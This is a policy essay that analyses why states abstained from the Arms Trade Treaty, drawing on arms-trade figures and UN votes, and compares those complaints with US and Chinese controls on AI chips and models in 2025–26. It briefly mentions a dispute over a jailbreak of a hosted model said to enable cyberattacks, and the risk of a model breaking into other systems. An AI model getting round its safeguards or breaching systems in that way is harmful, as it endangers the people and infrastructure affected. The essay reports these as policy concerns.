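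An objection can be correct whatever its motive, but motives help show whether a better text would have won over the abstaining states. Direct evidence of those motives is scarce. For their survey on the treaty, Varisco and colleagues wrote to 18 important states that had neither joined nor signed it, and only one answered. The best remaining evidence is what the abstaining states bought, sold and did afterwards.

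### Four explanations and what each predicts

| Explanation | Who should abstain | Who should join later |
|---|---|---|
| An importer's fear of refusal | Large importers, especially those that sellers have refused before | Possibly many, since staying out gives no protection |
| An exporter's commercial interest | Exporters that compete with the treaty's main supporters | Those that can join without losing customers |
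| A government's fear of scrutiny | Governments whose forces commit abuses, or that arm such forces, however much they trade | Very few, unless their conduct changes |
| Commitment to consensus | States that object to adopting any arms treaty by majority vote | Any of them, since they did not object to the text |

A buyer that stays out of the treaty is still subject to the risk assessments that Article 7 requires of exporting members, and joining would at least give it the right to ask those members about export licences for its purchases. A state that fears being refused arms but stays out for years therefore probably has another reason for doing so as well.

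It is hard to tell whether an abstaining government feared being refused arms or being scrutinised, because it had reason to fear both unless its record was good, in which case it had only politically motivated refusals to fear.

### Who buys and who sells

The Stockholm institute SIPRI publishes states' shares of the world trade in major arms, by volume. The table's figures for the years around the vote come from *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2013* (Wezeman and Wezeman, 2014), and the newest figures come from *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026). A dash means the state is not among the largest traders for which SIPRI lists a share.

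| State | Vote in April 2013 | Exports, 2009–13 | Exports, 2021–25 | Imports, 2009–13 | Imports, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Abstained | 27% | 6.8% | – | – |
| China | Abstained | 6% | 5.6% | 5% | 1.3% |
| India | Abstained | – | – | 14% | 8.2% |
| Saudi Arabia | Abstained | – | – | 4% | 6.8% |
| Qatar | Abstained | – | – | – | 6.4% |
| Kuwait | Abstained | – | – | – | 2.8% |
| Egypt | Abstained | – | – | – | 2.6% |
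| Indonesia | Abstained | – | – | – | 1.5% |
| United States | In favour | 29% | 42% | 4% | 2.9% |
| Pakistan | In favour | – | – | 5% | 4.2% |
| United Arab Emirates | In favour | – | – | 4% | 2.7% |

Large importers were more likely than other states to abstain. Three of the ten largest abstained (India, China and Saudi Arabia), compared with 20 of the other 183 UN members (11%). But the other seven large importers voted for the treaty, and China complained only about the procedure. Among the ten largest exporters, only Russia and China abstained.

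Trade explains the votes of the smaller abstaining states less well. Only nine of the 23 abstaining states are among the 40 largest arms importers of 2021–25. A small army can depend entirely on one foreign seller, so a state that imports few arms may still fear being refused them. However, Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador and Nicaragua all belonged to ALBA, a left-wing alliance that Cuba and Venezuela had founded in opposition to American influence, and Venezuela had announced that it would abstain too. Solidarity among allies may have influenced these votes as much as anything in the treaty, though ALBA's small Caribbean members did not abstain.

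A buyer's exposure to the treaty also depends on which states supply its arms. Russia, which also abstained, provided 75% of India's arms imports in 2009–13, so at first the treaty could affect at most a quarter of what India bought. India may have been thinking about future purchases. It had French aircraft and submarines on order and planned to buy 126 Rafale fighters. By 2021–25, France supplied 29% of India's arms imports and Russia's share had fallen to 40%.

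Fear of being refused arms is a more plausible motive for Egypt and Indonesia. In 2021–25 Egypt bought 87% of its major arms from France, Germany and Italy, and Indonesia bought 54% from Italy and France. All three sellers are parties to the treaty and must assess every sale. Both buyers had objected to letting the exporting state judge whether a sale should go ahead, and Indonesia had already faced American and European restrictions. Article 7 hardly affects Bahrain, which bought 99% of its arms from the United States, or Belarus, which bought practically all of its arms from Russia, because neither seller is a party.

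Sudan's arms imports fit the explanation that it abstained for fear of scrutiny. Around the time of the vote, it received 44 combat helicopters from Russia, 16 combat aircraft from Belarus and 170 tanks from Ukraine. According to Wezeman and Wezeman, it used some of these weapons in Darfur despite a UN embargo on arms for use there. Sudan, Russia and Belarus all abstained, citing the treaty's lack of a ban on arming non-state actors. None mentioned that a binding rule against breaking UN embargoes might hinder this trade.

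Sudan's stated objection still concerned a real danger. During the civil war that began in 2023, the Rapid Support Forces, which are fighting the army, received artillery and at least one air defence system from suppliers that George and colleagues could not identify.

### India and Pakistan

The complaint that the treaty favours exporters was not enough on its own to make a state abstain. Pakistan made nearly the same complaints as India and called the treaty "a product of and by the exporters", but voted in favour.

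India and Pakistan are a useful comparison because they had much in common. They were regional rivals and two of the world's three largest arms importers, and both had been under American sanctions for their nuclear tests. Pakistan had also suffered the kind of loss that India feared. In 1990 the United States cut off military sales to Pakistan over its nuclear programme and withheld F-16 fighters that Pakistan was already paying for. Even so, the United States was Pakistan's second-largest arms supplier in 2009–13, providing 27% of its imports.

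India and Pakistan may have voted differently for several reasons. India imported almost three times as much weaponry as Pakistan and had fought publicly for a clause protecting contracts, so a yes vote would have meant accepting a defeat. Pakistan may have wanted to look like the more responsible of the two rivals, or to please the United States. It could also vote yes without having to join the treaty, and thirteen years later both countries are still outside it.

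Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are another such pair. They are neighbouring monarchies, each accounted for about 4% of the world's arms imports, and both belonged to the Arab Group, which called the text unbalanced. The Emirates voted yes and Saudi Arabia abstained. The countries in each pair also differed in other ways, so these comparisons cannot prove why they voted as they did. But the complaint alone cannot explain the abstentions, because governments that shared it voted differently.

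### China and Ecuador join

Only two of the 23 abstaining states have joined the treaty, compared with about two-thirds of the other UN members. The text had not changed since 2013, so revisions cannot explain why those two joined.

China's accession in 2020 fits its purely procedural objection, but it also fits the other explanations. Between 2016–20 and 2021–25, China's arms imports fell by 72%, so it had less and less reason to fear that exporters would refuse to sell to it. Its own exports rose by 11%, which suggests that it did not lose many customers by joining. Pakistan took 61% of those exports, and China was never likely to refuse its closest military partner.

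The timing also suggests a diplomatic motive. China announced in September 2019 that it intended to join, five months after President Donald Trump said that the United States would not. By joining, China could present itself as more committed to international agreements than the United States while giving up little.

Ecuador had complained about "highly subjective" criteria as well as the procedure, but it joined in 2026 with the criteria unchanged. It had left ALBA in 2018, and by 2026 armed gangs had made it one of the most violent countries in Latin America. Its interests had moved closer to those of the Caribbean states, which had wanted a strict treaty to keep guns from criminals. Ecuador's objection may have been sincere, but these changes outweighed it.

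Five other states' objections to the procedure are harder to take at face value. Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and Nicaragua all complained in 2013 that the Arms Trade Treaty was adopted without consensus. At least four of them (Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador and Egypt) voted in 2017 for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which was also adopted by majority. They could fairly reply that nobody had promised consensus in 2017, but that would mean they had objected to a change of rules rather than to majority votes on arms treaties as such.

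### Russia stays out

Russia at first left open whether it would join. The day after the vote, its foreign ministry said the treaty could bring more order to the arms trade, but that many provisions needed further work before Russia could decide. It also said Russia's own standards were "much higher" than the treaty's (Interfax's *Russia to abstain from joining arms trade treaty for a while* (2013)).

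If Russia's standards were higher than the treaty's, it could have joined with few changes and then questioned its competitors' decisions at the conferences. Its refusal suggests either that its standards were not as high in practice or that it did not want other states to examine how it applied them. Either explanation points to fear of scrutiny, commercial interest or both.

Russia's later arms transfers also appear inconsistent with its main stated demand, a ban on arming non-state actors. George and colleagues report that Russia supplied major arms to 30 states and one non-state armed group in 2021–25. Unless the government of the territory had approved it, the delivery to the armed group was the kind of transfer Russia had wanted the treaty to forbid.

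Russia lost sales, as it had feared in 2013, but apparently not because of the treaty. Its arms exports fell by 64% between 2016–20 and 2021–25, largely because Algeria, China and Egypt bought much less from it. The treaty did not stop them from buying Russian arms, since Russia is not a party.

### India, Egypt, Indonesia and the Gulf states

India's explanation became more general over time. In autumn 2013 its delegate told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the text had not met India's requirements on the balance of obligations and on non-state actors (Parkar, *Statement by Mrs. Pratibha Parkar, Counsellor, PMI to UN*). India was then making a "full and thorough assessment" of the treaty. On 1 November 2022 it told the same committee that it "subscribes to the objective of the ATT" and that its own export controls met that objective. India said it was keeping the treaty under review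 and would abstain (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote*, 2022).

In 2022 India repeated neither of its 2013 complaints, but it again cited its "defense, security and foreign policy interests". On the same day it abstained on a resolution about the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, saying that it supported a world without these mines but that states with long borders had legitimate defence needs. The mine ban does not let exporting states judge importing states, so the objection to Article 7 cannot explain that abstention. India may be reluctant to accept treaties that limit its choices in defence, which would explain its staying outside the Arms Trade Treaty better than fear of being refused arms does.

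Egypt and Indonesia have not signed the treaty either. Given their arms trade, they could plausibly have abstained because they feared that exporters would refuse to sell them arms, but that fear does not explain why they have stayed out for 13 years. Joining would also require them to report on their arms trade and assess their exports, which a government that fears scrutiny would dislike.

The treaty has not closed the European arms market to Egypt, which was still the second-largest customer of both France and Germany in 2021–25. Egypt's total arms imports fell by 51% between 2016–20 and 2021–25, but this figure does not show how much of the fall came from sellers refusing orders and how much from Egypt placing fewer.

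Most of the Gulf states that abstained depend on the United States for arms, and it is not a party to the treaty. It supplied 77% of Saudi Arabia's arms imports in 2021–25, 62% of Kuwait's and 48% of Qatar's. Qatar's arms imports roughly doubled between the two periods, and Kuwait's grew ninefold. The Gulf states gave no individual reasons for abstaining in 2013, so there are no stated objections to compare with their conduct. Only Bahrain among them has since signed the treaty.

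### The yearly votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly regularly votes on a resolution supporting the treaty, first in its disarmament committee, where all members can vote, and then in the full Assembly. The full Assembly figures for 2021, 2023 and 2024 come from the UN General Assembly's voting records. The 2019 committee result comes from the United Nations, and the 2025 figures come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*.

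| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the treaty, April 2013 | 154 | 3 | 23 |
| Full Assembly, December 2013 | 152 | 0 | 29 |
| Committee, 2019 | 150 | 1 | 26 |
| Full Assembly, 2021 | 162 | 0 | 24 |
| Full Assembly, 2023 | 159 | 0 | 23 |
| Full Assembly, 2024 | 159 | 0 | 25 |
| Committee, 2025 | 148 | 1 | 24 |
| Full Assembly, 2025 | 153 | 1 | 22 |

The number of abstentions has hardly changed, but the group of abstaining states has. Angola and Bahrain, two of the 23 states that abstained in April 2013, voted in favour in 2021, while Armenia, which was not among the 23, abstained. Even in December 2013, at least three of the 29 abstaining states had neither abstained nor voted no in April, since only 26 states had done either.

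Votes on the yearly General Assembly resolution about the treaty are a weak measure of support for the treaty. In 2021 the treaty had 110 parties, so at least 52 of the 162 yes votes came from states that had not joined. Governments also take the wording of each year's resolution into account. In 2025 the full Assembly voted separately on two preamble paragraphs, and two states opposed each of them. Cuba, Egypt, India, Indonesia and Russia, which had all explained their abstentions in 2013, explained their votes again in 2025.

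Namuroy (2021) reported in *Small Arms and Light Weapons* that Cuba, Nicaragua and Syria dissociated themselves in 2021 from references to the Arms Trade Treaty in other resolutions on conventional arms. Their opposition seems too broad to come only from complaints that the treaty's criteria are unclear or its duties unfairly shared.

The abstaining states do not reject all arms control. On 29 October 2026 the committee voted by 178 to 1, with no abstentions, for a resolution on the illicit trade in small arms (日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026)). Only the United States voted against the resolution, which had passed without a vote in the four previous years. Unlike the resolution, the Arms Trade Treaty also governs sales that governments have approved. The difference in support fits both fear of refusal and fear of scrutiny, since both concern a government's own purchases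 and sales.

### The United States and Russia outside the treaty

The United States changed its position even though the treaty's text stayed the same. Under President Barack Obama, it voted for the treaty in April 2013 and signed it that September. Obama sent the treaty to the Senate in December 2016, but the Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, never voted on it.

In April 2019 Trump announced at the annual meeting of the National Rifle Association, the main American gun lobby, that the United States would renounce its signature of the treaty. In July the United States notified the UN that it did not intend to become a party and had no legal obligations from having signed. Trump presented the decision as a defence of American sovereignty and gun rights. The White House also argued that the treaty did little to stop irresponsible sales because Russia and China had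 not joined.

American votes at the UN changed with the president. In 2019, under Trump, the United States cast the only vote against the resolution in the committee. No state voted against it in 2021, 2023 or 2024, under Joe Biden, although Biden did not reverse the decision on the signature. In 2025, with Trump back in office, one state again voted against it, probably the United States, which had requested a vote along with Iran and Russia. Commercial interest cannot easily explain these changes, because the American arms industry's interests stayed much the same throughout.

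The two states' absence counts against the claim that the treaty serves the largest exporters. They supplied 56% of the world's major arms in 2009–13 and 49% in 2021–25. If membership gave large exporters a clear advantage, at least one of them should have wanted to join.

The claim that the treaty favours exporters could still be true in a different form, because an exporter can benefit from a treaty without joining it. In the patrol-boat example, the cheaper shipyard keeps its advantage as long as its country stays outside the treaty, and it can also sell to buyers that parties refuse to supply. On this view, the treaty favours exporters that stay out over those that join, rather than exporters in general.

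Export figures do not clearly support this either. Between 2016–20 and 2021–25, arms exports grew by 27% for the United States and 56% for Israel, which has signed but not ratified the treaty. Among the parties, they grew by 157% for Italy, 21% for France and 13% for the United Kingdom. The war in Ukraine and European rearmament changed demand so much that any effect of membership would be hard to find.

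The evidence is better for a weaker claim, that large exporters made sure the treaty would do little to restrict them. The United States did not become a party, but it influenced the text, which still applies to the states that joined.

Importing states have gained little from the United States' absence from the treaty, because the country is not bound by even the treaty's weak duty not to discriminate. A Gulf government that buys most of its arms from the United States therefore remains as dependent on American policy as it was before the treaty.

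## How far the objections apply to controls on AI supply

The complaint against the Arms Trade Treaty arose because a few states sell most of the world's arms, many states buy them, and the sellers judge the buyers. The AI supply chain has a similar structure, with even fewer sellers. A state whose firms provide chips, computing services or models is a supplier state, and one whose users depend on them is a recipient state. A state can be both, like the Netherlands, which supplies machines that chip factories need but has many users who depend on American models.

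### Who supplies AI

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train and run advanced models. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest sellers of computing services, are also American.

At the end of 2026, the strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models are hosted, meaning they stay on computers the company controls and customers use them over the internet. Chinese companies make the best downloadable models, which are some months behind. The developer of a downloadable model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy.

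The United States accounted for 42% of major arms exports in 2021–25, so a buyer it turned away could often go to France, Italy or Russia. But a government that wants the strongest hosted AI models can choose from three companies, and the US government can give orders to all three.

A US rule of January 2025 also applied controls to chips made abroad, whatever their destination, if they were the direct product of certain American technology or software. The United States had used similar leverage over arms when it blocked a Spanish sale to Venezuela of aircraft with American components.

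### Controls on chips and models since 2025

| Control | What it restricts | Who gets better treatment | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US diffusion rule, January 2025 | Advanced chips and the weights of the strongest unpublished models | The United States and 18 partners | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| US directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | Foreign nationals' access to two hosted models | Americans in theory, nobody in practice | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
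| US framework for new models, 2026 | Early access to the strongest new models | Users whom the government has vetted | In use but unpublished |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Exports of 23 AI technologies | Open-source exporters, who get simpler licensing | Draft, with advance registration of exports |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorted the world into three tiers in its diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Under the rule, BIS would normally approve licences for the 18 partners and refuse them for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia (BIS, 2025).

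Most other countries were in the middle tier, where each could import chips equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s in total from 2025 to 2027. The policy was to refuse exports above that cap, but a government that gave the United States certain assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100%. For model weights, BIS would apply a presumption of refusal to any user headquartered outside the top tier.

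The cap had exceptions. A buyer could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. A company that BIS approved for a particular country got an allocation separate from that country's. Only companies from the top tier could apply for the universal authorization, which did not require a new approval for each country (BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*).

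Every UN member in the top tier had voted for the Arms Trade Treaty, so none of the 23 states that abstained was in it. The tier matches the vote because both largely follow American alliances, not because the United States was rewarding states for their 2013 votes.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The supplier state thus accepted part of the recipients' complaint. The administration promised a replacement, and Digital Watch's *US scraps Biden AI chip export rule* reported that it intended to negotiate with countries one by one. Separate negotiations give rich or strategically useful countries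 room to bargain, but a small country may do worse than under a published cap.

The next control was aimed at a company, Anthropic. On the evening of 12 June 2026, it received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. Anthropic said that evening that it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

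It was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, and the legal basis is doubtful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them to remote access. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the control category for model weights had also disappeared along with the diffusion rule.

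The United States was also setting up a more general system. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary framework for the most capable new models. Within weeks the government had used it to shape the release terms of two such models, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House was deciding who could use the newest models, but an official denied that the White House approves companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

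China has begun to act as a supplier state too. Its draft export rules of 16 October 2026 cover 23 technologies and would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They do not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, the kind of access the American directive cut off, and they exempt technology that is already public. China's commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

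### What recipient states have said

India's position in 2026 closely resembles its position on the arms treaty. In 2025 it was in the middle tier and could get chips only by licence. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to build AI supply chains without China (Digital India's *India Joins Pax Silica at India AI Impact Summit 2026*). A Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis suggests that Indian officials would welcome the group's role in spreading American technology after the 2025 restrictions. Membership did not protect India from the June directive.

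S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, raised the reliability of access to AI at a Pax Silica summit in Washington. He said that if India was to use the technology, "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" (*India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026). American officials promised that access would not be a problem for "trusted partners". Krishnan told the South China Morning Post that there was also an understanding that the United States would not cut off access once granted (Seth, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*, 2026).

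The promise resembles the American assurances of 2013 that the arms treaty did not threaten India's supplies. No published text defines a trusted partner or sets out what India could do if the United States broke its word. Days later, Indian government sources said the United States was still working on its approval process and wanted some restrictions before wide distribution, according to *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). India has not relied on the promise alone. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control.

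Friendly states also complained. The January 2025 rule left 17 of the European Union's 27 members outside the top tier, and the European Commission said on the day of its release that it was concerned about restrictions on selected members. After the June directive, the French Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, said that Europe could not accept being an open market dependent on technologies "designed, funded, and controlled elsewhere" (*Between outrage and political pressure*). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* called for more European digital autonomy. In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that hospitals had been trying out.

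The Group of 77, which represents 134 developing countries at the UN, objected to this kind of dependence before the American controls on models existed. Its Havana declaration of September 2023 rejected technological monopolies and said that states dominant in information technology should not use it to hold back others' development. The declaration covered technology in general, so it is evidence of a long-standing suspicion, not a response to the diffusion rule.

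China made a similar argument in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which opposed technological monopolies, exclusive groups and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. Three years later it drafted its own export controls. These are milder for recipients than the June directive, but China too would decide alone which technologies to restrict.

### Monopoly or safety measure

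The Group of 77 and China came close to calling AI supply a cartel, and American statements give that view some support. The diffusion rule's preamble cites a 2018 law under which national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in technology. When the United States announced the rule's withdrawal, it also promised to "maintain global AI dominance". A recipient state can fairly conclude that the controls are meant to preserve an American advantage as well as to prevent harm.

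The safety argument is serious, though. According to the preamble, American experts had concluded that advanced models could help non-experts develop chemical or biological weapons, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The worst damage from such uses may occur far from the state that received the model, and the supplier cannot recall the weights once they have been copied. These reasons apply whether or not the supplier profits from the controls.

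Some defenders want the suppliers to act as a group. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies use their hold on the chip supply chain to regulate the most advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries and stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a coalition of democracies that would limit rivals' access to chips and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported the coalition.

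This plan works only because supply is concentrated. If 40 countries made advanced chips, a refusal by five of them would achieve little. Recipients resent this concentration, but ending it would make a dangerous model harder to contain. That does not justify every use suppliers make of their position. They can limit access to weapons knowledge without keeping their criteria secret or withdrawing a service with no warning.

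Refusing to supply AI can also have wider effects than refusing to supply arms. A state that cannot buy attack helicopters loses military power, but one that cannot use AI may also lose help with medicine, farming and teaching. BIS acknowledged these benefits in the preamble. Recipient states have no general legal right to be sold either AI or arms, but refusing to sell them AI needs a stronger justification.

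### Loose criteria

The complaint about loose criteria applies more strongly to the American controls of 2026 than to the Arms Trade Treaty. Article 7 of the treaty leaves "overriding risk" undefined, but it lists the harms an exporting state must consider. The June letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its framework for new models in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

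At the time of the June dispute, no published rule set how much danger was enough to withdraw a model. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said this one made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said it had found only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find too. Even if both sides had agreed on what the jailbreak could do, they would have had no published threshold to judge it against.

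Anthropic, an American supplier, asked for much the same thing as the abstaining states. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

AI controls can be more precise than this. The diffusion rule set a cap on chips for each middle-tier country, and BIS published a running count of the chips it had licensed, so a data centre company could work out whether its order would fit under the cap. But the rule listed the top-tier countries without setting a test that another country could pass to join them. This moved the discretion from decisions on single orders to the choice of which countries to list, much as Egypt's benchmarks would have moved it from the exporting state to the UN.

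The facts behind a decision may be easier to check for AI than for arms. Several testers can try the same model before its release, whereas nobody can test in advance whether a foreign army will bomb villages in its next offensive. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A recipient's experts could repeat such tests and contest the results, although tests can't predict who will misuse a model and did not prevent the dispute in June.

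### Political refusal and rival suppliers

The United States put Spain in the top tier and Portugal in the middle one, although both belong to the European Union and NATO. This makes it easy to suspect that the choice was political. The United States may have had another reason, such as a difference in how well each country could stop smuggling, but it did not give one in the list.

Treating the middle-tier countries alike was not obviously fair either. India and Fiji had the same basic cap, which allowed India one H100 for every 29,000 people and Fiji one for every 19 people. An equal cap made sense if BIS was worried about large clusters of chips, since a cluster is equally powerful in either country, but it made much less sense as a way to share out a useful technology.

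The complaint applies less well to the June directive, because the directive did not favour one recipient state over another. According to a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it was probably a contested safety measure carried out with the wrong legal instrument. The commentary rejects the idea that it was a deliberate kill switch against Europe, because the models became unavailable in the United States as well as in France and Japan.

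Politics may have influenced the choice of company instead. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable abilities, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* expressed suspicion that the administration was pursuing a feud over Anthropic's limits on military use. Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, leaving export controls as a last resort. The public evidence does not settle which account is right. Either way, recipient states lost access because of a quarrel between a supplier state and one of its own companies, a risk that arms buyers seldom face.

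Rival suppliers weaken a political refusal to supply AI more than a refusal to supply arms. A government that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one within hours, whereas a new fighter aircraft takes years to deliver. The downloaded copy will also keep working without spare parts, unlike the Indian navy's helicopters in 1998. The supplier cannot take it back, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

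The diffusion rule took this into account by exempting any model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published model. If matching that model took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a Chinese company then published one that would take 5 × 10²⁶ to match, every American model trained with less than the higher figure would no longer be controlled. Refusing to export those models would have achieved little, since a buyer could download something as good.

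A downloadable model is not a full substitute, however. A six-month-old model may be good enough for translating tax forms but far too old for defending a bank against attackers who use the newest model. A recipient also needs chips to run its copy, so a supplier state that controls chips can still limit the model's use. The developer can also stop publishing new versions, which would leave recipients with a working model that slowly becomes outdated.

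The United States has also tried to keep recipients from turning to Chinese suppliers. When BIS withdrew the diffusion rule, it announced guidance on the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's. This strengthens the complaint, because a supplier may refuse to sell to a recipient and also discourage it from buying elsewhere.

### Withdrawal after purchase

India's fear of losing what it had already contracted for is much more justified for hosted AI than for weapons. An exporting state can withhold undelivered helicopters or spare parts, but the helicopters already delivered still fly for a while. The company has to provide a hosted model anew each time somebody uses it. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. and switched off both models within hours.

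Suppose a recipient state's tax office uses a hosted model to process 40,000 returns a day, and the model is unavailable for the 18 days from 13 to 30 June. The backlog grows to 720,000 returns. If the office can then process 50,000 a day, it reduces the backlog by 10,000 a day and needs another 72 days to clear it. A refund for the 18 days would compensate for little of this delay.

The actual interruption was probably less harmful than that. The two models were new, so few public services could have depended on them, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. An order covering every model from a company, or from all three leading companies, would leave customers without that fallback. Governments could see this, which is partly why the reaction was strong. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged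 overnight", according to another article from the IAPP.

A government other than the supplier's own can also cause a service to be withdrawn. After the European Union imposed new sanctions on Russia, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company with Russian ties, and restored them days later. An article in Lawfare points out that the EU had used the same power it feared the United States might use. An Indian customer of an American company may therefore have to worry about European policy as well as American policy.

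Chips are closer to weapons in this respect. A recipient can normally keep using the chips it already has if the supplier state changes its rules, although it may be unable to replace them or get more. A state that fears withdrawal therefore has a reason to buy chips and run downloadable models on them, even if hosted models are better and cheaper. Discussion in India moved in this direction after June. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reported proposals for a $5 billion fund and for wider use of open-source models.

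### Unequal duties

The Arms Trade Treaty gives exporting states more duties than importing states. Under the US diffusion rule, by contrast, almost all the duties fell on others rather than on the supplier state. Even a buyer in a top-tier country had to certify that, without US permission, it would not pass its chips on to companies from outside that tier or rent them to such companies for training the strongest models. A middle-tier government that wanted a larger chip cap had to give assurances to the US government.

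American companies had duties too, since they needed licences and had to report some shipments, but they answered to their own government. The United States set no cap on its own chips. It offered middle-tier states a presumption that it would approve licences up to their cap, and it planned to review the allocations for later years annually. It dropped the system after four months. The complaint about unequal duties is therefore stronger for AI than for arms, where exporting states at least accepted obligations in a treaty that no exporter can change alone.

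Some duties on recipients are still fair. If thieves copy a dangerous model from a poorly secured data centre, people in many countries may suffer, so it is reasonable to require good security. But it is unfair to ask recipients for guarantees while promising them so little in return.

### Dangers that arise before a model leaves its developer

The Arms Trade Treaty does not limit how many weapons a state may make. The equivalent gap is more serious for AI, because a model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, whereas a stored missile does little harm until somebody fires it. Thieves could steal the model's weights, employees could misuse it, or the model could break into other computer systems without its developer intending it to.

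Export rules do little about these dangers, because they apply when a good crosses a border or a foreigner gets access to it. An American or Chinese export ban would not stop that country's own companies from training unsafe models at home. The diffusion rule's preamble mainly describes risks from malicious users.

The American framework of June 2026 goes somewhat further, since it has the security agencies measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before the model is released. But the benchmark is classified, and developers' participation is formally voluntary. Recipient states cannot see the results, although an attacker using a stolen American model could shut down their power grids as easily as the American grid.

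Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development of the most advanced AI in ways that independent auditors could verify. If they are right, supplier states cannot easily reply that rules on development would be impossible to check. Suppliers that restrict only their customers would then be doing so by choice, and recipients would have good reason to object.

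## Terms that would keep an AI agreement from favouring suppliers

An AI agreement could avoid the arms treaty's faults if it bound supplier states as well as their customers. Most terms that would do this would also slow decisions, weaken safeguards or cost suppliers money.

In September 2026 developing countries called for a greater role in shaping AI rules (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). As recipients, they have some bargaining power because suppliers compete for them. Stan (2026) reported in *China pitches free AI for the developing world* that in June the G7 discussed "trusted partner" access to American models, while China's top diplomat called for a global organization for AI cooperation.

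### Three treaties that offered access in return for restraint

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognizes their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and requires parties to help share equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all parties, including the five recognized nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

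Only India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Sudan are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years*. Article IV of the treaty does not oblige any supplier to make a particular sale. After India's nuclear test of 1974, the main suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and added their own conditions for sales. In 2008 the group exempted India from its rule that buyers must open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, so India obtained the trade without making the promise that other states had made to get it.

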